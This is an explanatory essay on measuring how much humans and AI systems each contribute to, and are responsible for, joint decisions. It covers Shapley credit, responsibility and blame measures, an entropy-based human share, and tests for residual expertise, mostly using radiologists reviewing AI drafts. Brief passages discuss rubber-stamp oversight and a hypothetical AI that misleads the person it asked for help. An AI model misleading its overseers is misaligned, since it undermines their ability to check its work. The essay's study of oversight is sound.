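Removing a person complicates these experiments because her colleagues may notice and work differently. An AI that drafts reports will produce the same drafts whether or not anyone reads them, unless someone changes its instructions. But a radiologist may take more care when she knows nobody will check her work than when she knows somebody will. Removing one reviewer can therefore change the other's performance, and the effect may grow or fade over several months.

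Some people also have more than one role, so the hospital has to decide which roles to remove them from. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four language models of different sizes competed for tasks by submitting plans, scored one another's plans and could learn from past plans. To calculate Shapley values, the researchers removed a model from all of these roles at once. The smallest model had carried out only about 5% of the programming tasks by the end, but received between 9% and 26% of the credit, depending on the tasks' difficulty.

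Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its scoring and its contributions to the shared memory. But the Shapley value also credits a model for tasks it could have done without the others, as it does for the skilled approver. On the easiest programming tasks, the smallest model did about 92% as well as the largest, so a share near a quarter would be unsurprising even if it never helped the others. Similarly, if a senior radiologist reads few scans but advises her colleagues, her Shapley value alone would not show how much of her credit came from the advice.

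### Masking one agent

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training a team of AI agents in which a planner divides a question into subtasks and gives them to workers. After each attempt, a worker's credit is the team's score minus the score with that worker masked and everything the other agents did unchanged. The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is a leave-one-out measure, so two workers who find the same answer can both get zero credit.

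The method can't mask the planner, because without a plan there are no subtasks. Instead, it gives the planner a share of the workers' average credit, counting any negative credit as zero. If one worker has a credit of +1 and another −1, the planner gets half of what it would get from two workers with +1 each. A human manager credited this way would have little reason to prefer a useless assignment to a harmful one.

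SHARP worked well as a training method. Teams trained with it averaged 32.56 on four sets of research and reasoning questions, against 30.81 for the best competing method. On one of the four sets, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 47.60% when only the planner received this extra credit, to 48.00% when only the workers did, and to 50.76% when both did. After training, about 13% of the workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The other 83% made no measurable difference when masked, which could mean that their work was useless or that another worker had duplicated it.

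If a hospital keeps the AI's drafts, it can easily imitate masking for a human reviewer by replacing each signed report with its draft. This removes the reviewer's edits and changes nothing else, so the baseline is a system that sends drafts out automatically. This baseline doesn't show what a colleague would have done in the reviewer's place.

### Tracing credit through a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate Shapley values without removing any agents. They start with the points in a team's final answer that earn marks. A language model traces each point back through the agents' messages to the statements it came from. They then find the smallest sets of agents whose work was enough to produce each point, and calculate the Shapley values from those sets.

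In one example, agent B supplies a key piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E uses B's original version to write the answer. B and E each get half the credit. C gets none, because the answer didn't need the rewritten version.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their values equal the ordinary Shapley values if a point's appearance in the answer depends only on which agents take part, the record shows everything relevant, no agent's work hides another's, and the order of the work does not matter.

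They tested this on 50 medical questions, using three agents whose separate tasks met the conditions. Their method scored 0.814 for agreement with the exact Shapley rankings, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. Their method averaged 13.7 language model calls per question, 85.7% fewer than the exact calculation.

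To check whether the traced connections were real, they also deleted the statements a point supposedly came from and reran the agent. The point appeared in only about 2% of the new outputs, compared with 96% when they reworded the statements without changing their meaning. This is good evidence for the connections the method finds, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

A human reviewer would often break the conditions. If she deletes a false sentence from a draft, the final report doesn't show the deletion. If she studies a scan for ten minutes and agrees with the draft, the record is the same as if she had signed without looking. The method would also need a rule for signatures, because an agent that passes a statement on unchanged can count as a necessary step. If the report must pass through the radiologist, she and the AI would then each get half the credit, as they do when nothing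 goes out unsigned. If her signature doesn't count as a step, the AI gets all the credit. So even though this method removes no one, someone still has to choose between the two columns of the approval-gate table.

### Credit for routes not taken

A baseline describes what would happen without a participant. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider another alternative, in which everyone stays but the creator produces the result differently. In the earlier example of the writer, the Shapley value can give her more credit for her own poor draft, worth perhaps 0.1, than for using an AI's excellent one, worth 1.

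Basing credit partly on the route the person didn't take could solve this problem, but the usual axioms provably rule it out. Under efficiency and additivity together, credit can depend only on the route actually taken. The same holds if we replace additivity with the weaker condition that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when considered together.

They also give a rule that does reward the better choice, but it isn't additive. It divides the value of the finished work equally among everyone who could have contributed by any available route. The writer gets half of 1 for using the AI's draft and half of 0.1 for writing her own. But she gets 0.5 for a text she contributed nothing to, because she could have written a worse one. This rule may be useful for paying writers, but it would be a bad test of whether a reviewer improves the AI's work, because it would reward her for ability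 she didn't use.

### Responsibility for one case

All these measures of credit can be averaged over many cases, but a patient harmed by a wrong report wants to know who was responsible for that report. The radiologist who corrected 50 wrong drafts but introduced 50 new errors had an average contribution of zero, yet 50 patients received a wrong report because of her. A reviewer who improves results on average can also be fully responsible for a particular mistake.

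Measures of responsibility usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted differently, not if she had been absent. Suppose a radiologist who signs every draft report signs a wrong one. If drafts go out automatically in her absence, the patient would have received the same wrong report, so by that comparison she contributed nothing to the error. A measure of responsibility would usually count her failure to correct the draft.

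Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility as

1 ÷ (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. Anyone whose action was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

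For the wrong report, N is zero for both the AI and the radiologist, since either a correct draft or a correction would have prevented the error. So both have a degree of responsibility of 1, which is possible because degrees don't have to add up to 1. If a second reviewer could also have corrected the report, all three have a degree of 1. But if three reviewers vote on each draft and all approve a wrong one, each reviewer's degree is 1/2, because one other vote would have to change before theirs could change the outcome.

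The measure also gives credit where leave-one-out doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken without Suzy, but she has a degree of 1/2 and Billy has 0. Similarly, a radiologist who corrects an error that a later reviewer would have caught has a degree of 1/2 for the correct report.

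Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. If a radiologist knows that one draft in ten contains an error she could catch, and signs one without reading it, her degree of blame for a wrong report is 1/10. Her responsibility is 1 if that draft contains such an error and 0 if it doesn't. They add that what she should have known may matter more in law than what she knew. Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions, so they don't determine whether she did anything morally wrong.

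There is some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which this measure predicted people's judgements about members of a group better than a simple test of whether the outcome would have changed.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the measure considers only the smallest group that could have changed the result. Suppose players 1 and 3 together could have changed it, and so could players 2 and 3. The measure gives all three a degree of 1/2, although both groups need player 3. A Shapley value that counts every such group gives player 3 two-thirds and the others one-sixth each.

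### Blame for not doing better

The comparison with acting differently also works for average performance. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) measures the gap between what a team of agents achieved and the best it could have achieved. It compares each agent with the best that agent could have done, rather than with its absence. A radiologist who signs all 100 drafts, ten of which are wrong, makes no difference compared with automatic approval. If she could have caught six of the errors without introducing any, this approach gives her 6 points of blame. It is difficult to establish that she could have caught six.

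They prove that dividing this blame by Shapley value can penalise an agent for improving. In an invented example, a reviewer can either trust the AI's drafts or read every scan afresh, with these results:

| | With today's AI | With an ideal AI |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts the drafts | 80% | 100% |
| She reads every scan afresh | 82% | 90% |

Her Shapley blame is the average of two losses. The first is the accuracy she could gain by changing her method with today's AI, and the second is the accuracy her method would lose with an ideal AI. If she trusts the drafts, the losses are 2 and 0 points, so her blame is 1 point. If she reads every scan afresh, they are 0 and 10, so her blame rises to 5 points even though accuracy has improved. The increase comes from the second loss, which depends on an AI the hospital doesn't have.

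Counting only what she could gain with today's AI avoids this, and her blame falls from 2 points to 0 when she switches to the better method. But if two reviewers could each have caught the same ten errors, each gets 10 points of blame, even though the total shortfall is only 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose that uncertainty about how someone behaved should never increase their blame. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses responsibility for specific events in a sequence of decisions, rather than for average performance.

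Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider both the average and the single case. In their model, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. Their baseline is a person who decides every case without the AI. On average, the combined system is blameworthy to the extent that it makes more mistakes than that person would, but less so if it saves money.

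To assign responsibility for a single mistake, Qi and colleagues ask whether the person would have made it too. If not, the mistake was avoidable, and they hold the AI and whoever designed the flagging responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake, it was unavoidable, and they hold the person responsible if the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the designer responsible if it didn't. Flagging an unavoidable mistake would not have changed the outcome, but they argue that a responsible AI should still have considered asking for help.

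Their scheme is less clear when the AI asks for human help with a case and then misleads the person. A radiologist who would have read the scan correctly on her own might accept the AI's wrong suggestion. Under their definition the mistake was avoidable, so responsibility falls on the AI and the designer. But their reason for assigning it this way is that the AI should have asked for human help, and in this case it did.

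## How much the person influences the outcome

A radiologist who signs every AI draft unchanged has a marginal contribution of zero, and so does one who overrides 100 of 1,000 drafts and is wrong in half of those cases. A measure of influence can distinguish the two. A hospital can calculate it from a record of the AI's recommendations and the final decisions, without having to decide what would happen without the radiologist.

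*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much the person influences the outcome, based on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Its main example is autonomous weapons. Governments have responded to public concern about these weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, and Douer and Meyer wanted to calculate how much difference that human makes.

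### Entropy and the person's share

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict something. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If half of a hospital's reports find disease, the next report is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If only 3% find disease, "normal" is nearly always a correct guess, and the entropy is 0.19 bits. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

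In the Responsibility Quantification model, Z is the action finally taken. The Y variables cover everything on the machine's side, namely the data it collected, its analysis of them and the action it selected. The person's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about Z that these variables leave unexplained:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) ÷ H(Z)

If the AI gives a yes-or-no recommendation, Y, and the person makes the final decision, this becomes [H(Y, Z) − H(Y)] ÷ H(Z), where H(Y, Z) is the entropy of Y and Z together. Douer and Meyer call the result causal responsibility and distinguish it from the duties an employer assigns and from legal or moral responsibility.

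The draft determines the report for the radiologist who signs everything, so her share is 0. Suppose half of the AI's drafts report disease, and the other radiologist overrides one in ten of those and one in ten of the rest. Given the draft, there is still a 10% chance that the final report differs from it, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.47 bits. Without the draft, the report's entropy is 1 bit, so her share is 0.47/1 = 0.47.

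She changed only 10% of the reports, so a share of 0.47 does not mean that she decided 47% of them. Entropy rises steeply with the first few exceptions. Overriding 1% of the drafts in the same way would give her a share of 0.08. The share also depends on how varied the decisions are. In a breast screening programme whose AI recalls 3% of women, a radiologist who overrides 1% of its recalls and 1% of its all-clears has a share of about 0.34, because the outcomes were already fairly predictable. Comparing shares between departments with very different caseloads could therefore be misleading.

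### How the AI's ability affects the share

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not, while an operator decides whether to engage. They use signal detection theory, a standard model of how well someone can pick out a signal from noise. Each object produces a reading, which tends to be higher for targets than for other objects, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average readings for targets and for other objects, in standard deviations. With a sensitivity of 0, a judge can only guess. With a threshold halfway between the averages, a judge with a sensitivity of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87% of the time.

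The operator and the AI observe different properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The AI's sensitivity and threshold determine how often it makes each kind of error. An ideal operator knows these error rates and uses them to revise the probability that the object is a target, upwards if the AI has classified it as one and downwards if not. The operator therefore needs only weak evidence of their own to engage an object that the AI has classified as a target, but strong evidence to engage any other. The operator's two evidence thresholds give the probability of every combination of AI classification and human decision, and the entropies are calculated from these probabilities.

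In the main example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the operator and the AI's designers agree about how bad each kind of error is. The operator's share falls as the AI's sensitivity rises, to below 20% when the AI is more than twice as sensitive as the operator and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40–60% when both are good. It is 60–80% when both are poor, because the AI's classification isn't much help and the operator relies mostly on their own reading.

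The share is the same whether the operator must authorise each engagement or can only abort it, because the model ignores time and the operator receives the same information in both roles. A real operator might have too little time to abort. Baum and Laux consider the two roles, the gate and the switch, different in kind.

The operator's share can rise when their priorities differ from those of the AI's designers, even if the AI is much better at telling targets from other objects. Suppose the operator considers hitting a civilian far worse than the designers did. The AI will then classify objects as targets on evidence that the operator finds too weak, so the operator has to rely more on their own reading. When the AI was three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share was under 10% if their thresholds were similar, but 40–50% if the thresholds differed by a factor of more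 than ten.

### Students with a better aid

These are predictions about an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested them on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw an item, drawn as a rectangle, and had to accept or reject it. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be longer than good ones. A red or green square showed how an automatic system had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one. After each trial they found out whether they had been right.

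The researchers gave half of the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half a sensitivity of 2.3 by changing how much the two ranges of length overlapped. Every student did 100 trials with a system of sensitivity 1 and 100 with a system of sensitivity 2.3. The first 50 trials with each system were practice. The last column of the table shows the marginal human contribution, using sensitivity as v.

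| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Pair's sensitivity | Pair minus system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The measured shares rose and fell as the model predicted, but in the second row, students with poor sensitivity and an accurate system had a share of 46%, nearly four times the prediction. These students and the system together did worse than the system alone. Douer and Meyer point out that these students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square.

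This row also shows how far apart the different measures of contribution can be. Guessing has a sensitivity of 0, so v(∅) = 0. The students never worked without a system, but the researchers had set their sensitivity at 1, so v(H) can be taken as 1. The two-player Shapley formula then gives

φ_H = ½(1 − 0) + ½(2.0 − 2.3) = 0.35

The marginal human contribution is 2.0 − 2.3 = −0.3, so the students made the results worse even though they had nearly half of the influence and a positive Shapley value.

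Douer and Meyer repeated this condition in a second experiment and reported the students' average thresholds, which help explain what went wrong. With those thresholds, a student would overrule the accurate system on about 10% of items and be right only about four times in ten. An ideal student with the same sensitivity would overrule it on fewer than 2% of items and be right about six times in ten. Even that would raise accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the students had almost nothing to gain by intervening and quite a lot to lose.

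The students could tell that the accurate system was better, rating its ability 5.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for the other system. They also had a fairly good idea of how much they influenced the decisions, since their ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares. Douer and Meyer conclude that the weaker students overestimated their own ability relative to the accurate system's. An employee who truthfully says that she often changes the AI's decisions could also be overestimating her ability relative to the AI's.

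Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions, but a correlation can be very high even if the predictions are consistently too low at one end of the range. The predictions ran from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares ran only from 43% to 85%. The model ranked the conditions well but badly underestimated how much people intervene when they have little to add.

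### A system with different priorities

The second experiment also tested the effect of a system having different priorities from the students. The 30 students all had a sensitivity of 1, and both systems had a sensitivity of 2.3. One system used a threshold that suited the students' scoring rules. The other used a threshold set to let very few defects through. It flagged 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the good ones, so a red square was right only about half the time.

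| System's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share | Pair's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the students' scoring | 12% | 43% | 2.0 |
| Extremely cautious | 73% | 85% | 1.0 |

The students relied much less on the cautious system, as the model predicts. The pair's sensitivity was 1.0, well below the system's 2.3. Sensitivity measures only the ability to tell good items from defective ones, not whether the threshold is sensible. If the students had followed every red and green square from the cautious system, they would have been right on about 61% of items. A pair with a sensitivity of 1.0 and a balanced threshold, which is roughly what the students used, is right on about 69%. The students' marginal contribution was therefore about +8 percentage points if v is accuracy, but −1.3 if v is sensitivity.

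A hospital could face the same situation with an AI set by its maker to flag almost anything suspicious. The radiologists might be worse than the AI at telling diseased scans from healthy ones and still improve the decisions by dismissing the weakest flags. But changing the AI's threshold might improve the decisions more than the radiologists do. In the experiment, the same system with a suitable threshold was right 87% of the time without any help.

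### Why noise counts as influence

The most serious objection to the measure is that it can't distinguish good judgement from random behaviour. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on cases of which half are positive, and its errors are equally common in both directions. The table shows what happens with five different reviewers:

| What the reviewer does | Person's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
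| Reverses exactly the 10% that are wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Reverses 10% at random | 0.47 | 82% |
| Reverses 10%, all of them correct | 0.47 | 80% |
| Ignores the AI and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses every decision | 0 | 10% |

The first three reviewers have the same share because entropy depends only on how often the reviewer departs from the AI, not on which cases she chooses. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who only does damage. The coin-tosser gets the highest possible share. The last reviewer changes every outcome but has a share of zero, because anyone who knows the AI's recommendation can predict her decision exactly. Her case is unlikely in practice, but it shows that the share measures unpredictability.

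This objection applies less to the model's predictions than to its measurements. An ideal operator never acts at random, so each departure from the AI reflects information that the operator has and the AI lacks. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model to a real-world setting, therefore describes the calculated share as the optimal level of responsibility for a rational human. Real people also depart from the AI because they are tired, distracted or overconfident. The formula counts all uncertainty the AI doesn't explain as the person's contribution, so these departures also raise the measured share.

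A second problem is that two people or systems can agree without influencing each other. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan without seeing the AI's output. She and the AI are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of scans because both are usually right. The AI's output therefore helps to predict hers, and her share is 0.68, even though the AI had no influence on her.

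Douer and Meyer state, as a formal result of their model, that the person's share approaches 1 as the person's sensitivity becomes much greater than the AI's. This holds if the AI is close to guessing, but not if the AI is fairly good and the person keeps getting better. In the factory experiment, a perfect inspector who never looked at the weaker system's square would have had a share of about 89%, because the system agreed with her whenever it was right, which was 69% of the time.

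To find out whether a radiologist is deferring to the AI or agreeing with it independently, a hospital would have to change what she sees. For example, it could hide the AI's output on some scans, or show her an incorrect output, and compare her decisions with those she makes when the output is unaltered.

### Responsibility for a single decision

The share is an average over many decisions, so it can't be calculated for a single disastrous decision, where an investigator sees only one recommendation and one action. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) introduces two further measures for such cases. The paper mentions the Swiss bank UBS, where senior managers resigned after the bank failed to act on a warning from its risk systems and lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011. But warning systems produce many false alarms, so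 whether someone should have acted on a particular warning depends on what else they knew.

One of the new measures concerns the information behind the decision. It takes the probabilities a rational person would assign to each possibility using everything she knew at the time, and compares them with those she would have assigned using only the AI's information and using only her own. The closer her full judgement is to the one based on her own information, compared with the one based on the AI's, the higher her share. If either source alone would lead her to exactly the same probabilities, her share is one half.

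The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given those probabilities:

reasonableness = e^(U(action taken) − U(best action))

Here U is the expected value of an action, with costs counted as negative. The best available action scores 1, and an action worth one unit less scores 0.37. If a reviewer reverses a well-founded recommendation at random, the choice will usually score badly, so this measure partly addresses the objection about noise. But reasonableness scores depend on the units, so they are comparable only when everyone uses the same scale. If the hospital used units a tenth of the size, the action that scored 0.37 would be worth ten units less than the best one and would score 0.00005. An investigator also has to reconstruct what the person knew and what she should have concluded from it.

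### What the share is still good for

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model requires the person and the AI to behave consistently over time, so it doesn't apply directly while someone is still learning or getting tired. The weapon example also assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the AI is and observes something unrelated to what the AI observes. It leaves out workload, stress and time pressure. The assumption about unrelated observations will often fail in a hospital, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. An ideal radiologist would then have less to add than the model predicts.

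Even so, the share can be useful before an organisation installs a system. If the AI will be three times as sensitive as its operators and will use the same priorities, the model predicts that ideal operators would hardly ever change its decisions. The organisation can then give the operators an independent source of information or find them a more useful role. A rough estimate of the ratio between the two sensitivities is often enough for this.

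Once the system is running, a human share close to zero over thousands of decisions is an easily detected warning sign. Douer and Meyer mention an operator in an isolated room who authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The operator's share is zero, and someone could see this from the records without establishing which firings were justified.

An operator with a low share can still improve the outcome. The radiologist in the earlier example, who overrode ten of 1,000 drafts and was right about eight, made a positive marginal contribution, but her share would be only about 0.08 if half of the drafts found disease. The reviewer who reversed 10% of decisions at random had a share almost six times as high, so a high share is not evidence of good oversight.

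### Measuring the human share of a text

Information theory can also be applied to writing, where there may be no correct answer to compare with the result. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* deals with texts that an AI writes from a person's instructions. Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and assign a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a finished text, y, gives the probability p(y) that the model would have written exactly that text. The text's self-information is

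I(y) = −log p(y)

A text that the model finds predictable has low self-information, and a surprising one has high self-information. Repeating the calculation with the person's input, x, in front of the text gives I(y | x), the surprise that remains once the model has seen the input. The difference between the two is the mutual information, and the human contribution is its share of the total:

human contribution = [I(y) − I(y | x)] ÷ I(y)

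Suppose a text has 100 tokens. Without the person's instructions, the model gives each token a probability of 1/8, which is 3 bits of surprise, or 300 bits in all. With the instructions, each token has a probability of 1/2, which is 1 bit, or 100 bits in all. The instructions account for 200 of the 300 bits, so the human contribution is 67%.

Whereas Douer and Meyer take the AI's side as known and attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person, this approach takes the person's input as known and attributes the remainder to the AI. Random choices by the AI therefore lower the human share. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, the measured human contribution generally fell, even though the person's input was the same.

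### How well the text measure works

To test the measure on texts with known differences in human input, the researchers started with 2,000 examples each of news articles, paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Language models then either polished the complete text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The measured human contribution fell in that order for every kind of text. It also fell, as expected, when the AI wrote a longer text from the same title. Asking for a different writing style made little difference.

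The researchers also asked three annotators to compare 1,500 pairs of examples and choose the one with more human contribution. The majority's choice matched the measure in about 96% of pairs. This test was fairly easy, because it included only pairs whose measured contributions differed by more than 10 percentage points. Most disagreements were in pairs that differed by less than 20 points, so the measure would probably do worse at separating similar cases.

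Companies often keep their models' probabilities private, so the researchers also tried using one model to measure the human contribution to texts written by another. The measured contributions still fell in the expected order. The researchers then used this method on real ChatGPT conversations. The human contribution was 93% when a user supplied a story and asked for it to be rewritten in the second person, and 16% when a user asked for 50 words about an animal that is half elephant and half mouse.

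The first of these results depends on the person having written the story. The measure counts everything in the prompt as human input, so a student could have one AI write an essay, paste it into another for polishing, and receive a very high score. The researchers tested two other ways of cheating, telling the model to use words it rarely uses and telling it to imitate human writing, and report that the measure withstood both. Pasting in another AI's text is simpler and exploits how the measure defines human input, so a school or publisher would need separate evidence of where the input came from.

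The measure also doesn't count work that a person does after the AI has finished. Someone who asks for 50 poems and carefully picks the best gets no credit for the choice. The researchers warn that editing, selecting and arranging AI-generated material can matter for copyright, and that the information a person contributes shouldn't be equated with creativity or originality. The measure could work for a radiologist who dictates her findings and has the AI write the report. If the AI writes a draft first and she corrects it, the measure leaves out her corrections.

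Even when the person's input comes first, the amount of information it contributes doesn't show how much it affects the outcome. If a radiologist tells an AI to write "no evidence of cancer", the word "no" may account for a tiny part of the finished report's information, but without it the report would have the opposite meaning.

### Estimating the share without the prompt

Teachers and editors usually see only the finished text. For these cases, the researchers estimate the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to it. They assume that if a prompt really produced the text, the model would not find the text too surprising after seeing that prompt. From real conversations, they set the limit for one of their models, Llama-3, at an average surprise of 0.55 per token. The minimum human contribution is then

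1 − 0.55 ÷ (average surprise per token without a prompt)

If a text has an average surprise of 2 without a prompt, the person must have supplied at least 73% of its information. If the average is below 0.55, the result is negative, which the researchers take to mean that the text could have been written with little or no human input. These estimates matched the annotators' judgments on about 93% of the same pairs.

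Without the prompt, the estimate depends entirely on how predictable the text is to the model, so it has the same weakness as Douer and Meyer's share. A writer with original ideas will score highly, but so will someone who types at random. Random text with an average surprise of 5.5 per token has a minimum human contribution of 90%.

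## Whether the person knows something that would change the decision

A reviewer who reverses an AI's decisions at random changes many outcomes but adds no information. Researchers distinguish such a reviewer from a useful one by looking for residual expertise, which is information in the person's judgement that helps predict the truth and that the AI lacks.

Comparing a person's accuracy with an AI's can't show whether the person knows something that would change the decision. Suppose an AI uses blood tests to predict which emergency patients need treatment. A physician sees the same tests and also talks to the patients, but she interprets the tests less consistently than the AI does. Her predictions may be worse overall, even though she learns things from the conversations that the AI has no access to.

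### Testing for residual expertise

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose a statistical test for such cases, called ExpertTest. It starts from the assumption that the person adds nothing, which would make her judgement independent of the truth among patients with the same inputs to the AI.

Suppose two patients have identical blood tests. The physician admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need treatment. If she knew nothing beyond the blood tests, she would have been just as likely to admit the other patient. One such pair could be luck, but a long run of them would be hard to explain unless she knew something the tests didn't show.

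The researchers first pair patients whose inputs are identical or as similar as possible. For each pair, a computer tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the physician's two decisions. It then counts the errors in the whole data set, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled data sets with fewer errors than the original, with another coin toss to settle ties. A small p-value means physicians with no extra information would rarely have done so well.

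Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency physicians decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool for this decision, rates a patient's risk from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics, such as haemoglobin and blood pressure. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or had to return within 30 days.

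| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught almost as many serious cases as the physicians did, with fewer unnecessary admissions. A hospital that looked only at these figures might replace the physicians with the score.

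But the physicians could tell apart patients whom the score could not distinguish. Among 100 pairs, swapping the decisions changed the number of errors in only six, and the physicians had made the better choice in five of those. There are 64 ways to swap or not swap six pairs. One gives fewer errors than the original decisions and six give the same number. Counting half of the ties, the p-value should be about (1 + 3) ÷ 64, or 0.06, as the researchers found. With 1,000 pairs, the physicians had made the better choice in 42 and the worse choice in 2, and the p-value was below 0.001.

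The physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding more severe and which the score leaves out. If so, adding blood thinners to the score would eliminate some of their residual expertise. The test shows only that no algorithm limited to the same nine inputs could capture everything the physicians used.

The p-value also gives little idea of how useful the extra knowledge was. The physicians made good choices in only 42 of 1,000 pairs, but they admitted most patients, so they had few chances to show that they could tell two similar patients apart. The test also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome they are supposed to predict, such as an admission that prevents a death. This problem is smaller than usual in the bleeding study, because a specialist typically decided on urgent treatment and the records showed which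 patients came back.

ExpertTest works poorly for X-rays because it needs patients with nearly identical inputs. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group patients whom a set of algorithms can't distinguish. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the patients. Among them, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of those whose lungs had not collapsed, but missed 7% to 27% of the real cases. The researchers took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the truth, which may have favoured the three being tested.

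In another of their experiments, people looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm was right 72% of the time, and the most accurate set of participants was right 67% of the time. The participants' guesses still helped predict success among photographs that the algorithm rated about the same.

### Putting a value on the information

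In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, the researchers measure how much a person's extra information could be worth. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of AI prediction, human judgement and outcome occurs, and who always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Let R be the average payoff that this decision-maker achieves with a given set of information. The agent-complementary information value of the person's judgement is then

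R(AI's prediction and person's judgement) − R(AI's prediction alone)

This resembles the marginal human contribution, v(HA) − v(A), except that the ideal decision-maker takes the place of the real pair. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose again that an AI is right 90% of the time on cases of which half are positive, with errors equally common in both directions. The four reviewers below all have the same influence on the outcome, 0.47 by Douer and Meyer's measure:

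| What the reviewer does | Marginal human contribution (points) | Information value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses exactly the 10% that are wrong | +10 | 10 |
| Reverses 10% at random | −8 | 0 |
| Reverses 10%, all of them correct | −10 | 0 |
| Reverses exactly the 90% that are correct | −90 | 10 |

Information value distinguishes the perfect reviewer from the random one. It is never negative, because the ideal decision-maker can ignore a useless judgement. But the reviewer who is wrong every time scores as highly as the perfect one, because anyone who knew her record could always be right by doing the opposite of what she decided.

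To estimate the value from real data, the researchers train one model to predict the truth from the AI's output alone and another to predict it from the AI's output and the person's judgement. They work out the best action according to each model and compare the average payoffs.

They did this for chest X-rays from a large hospital database, using five AI models and the written reports of the hospital's radiologists. They used two blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth, instead of other radiologists' opinions. For every model, the reports and the predictions each added value to the other. This is better evidence of residual expertise than agreement with other radiologists, who may share the same mistakes.

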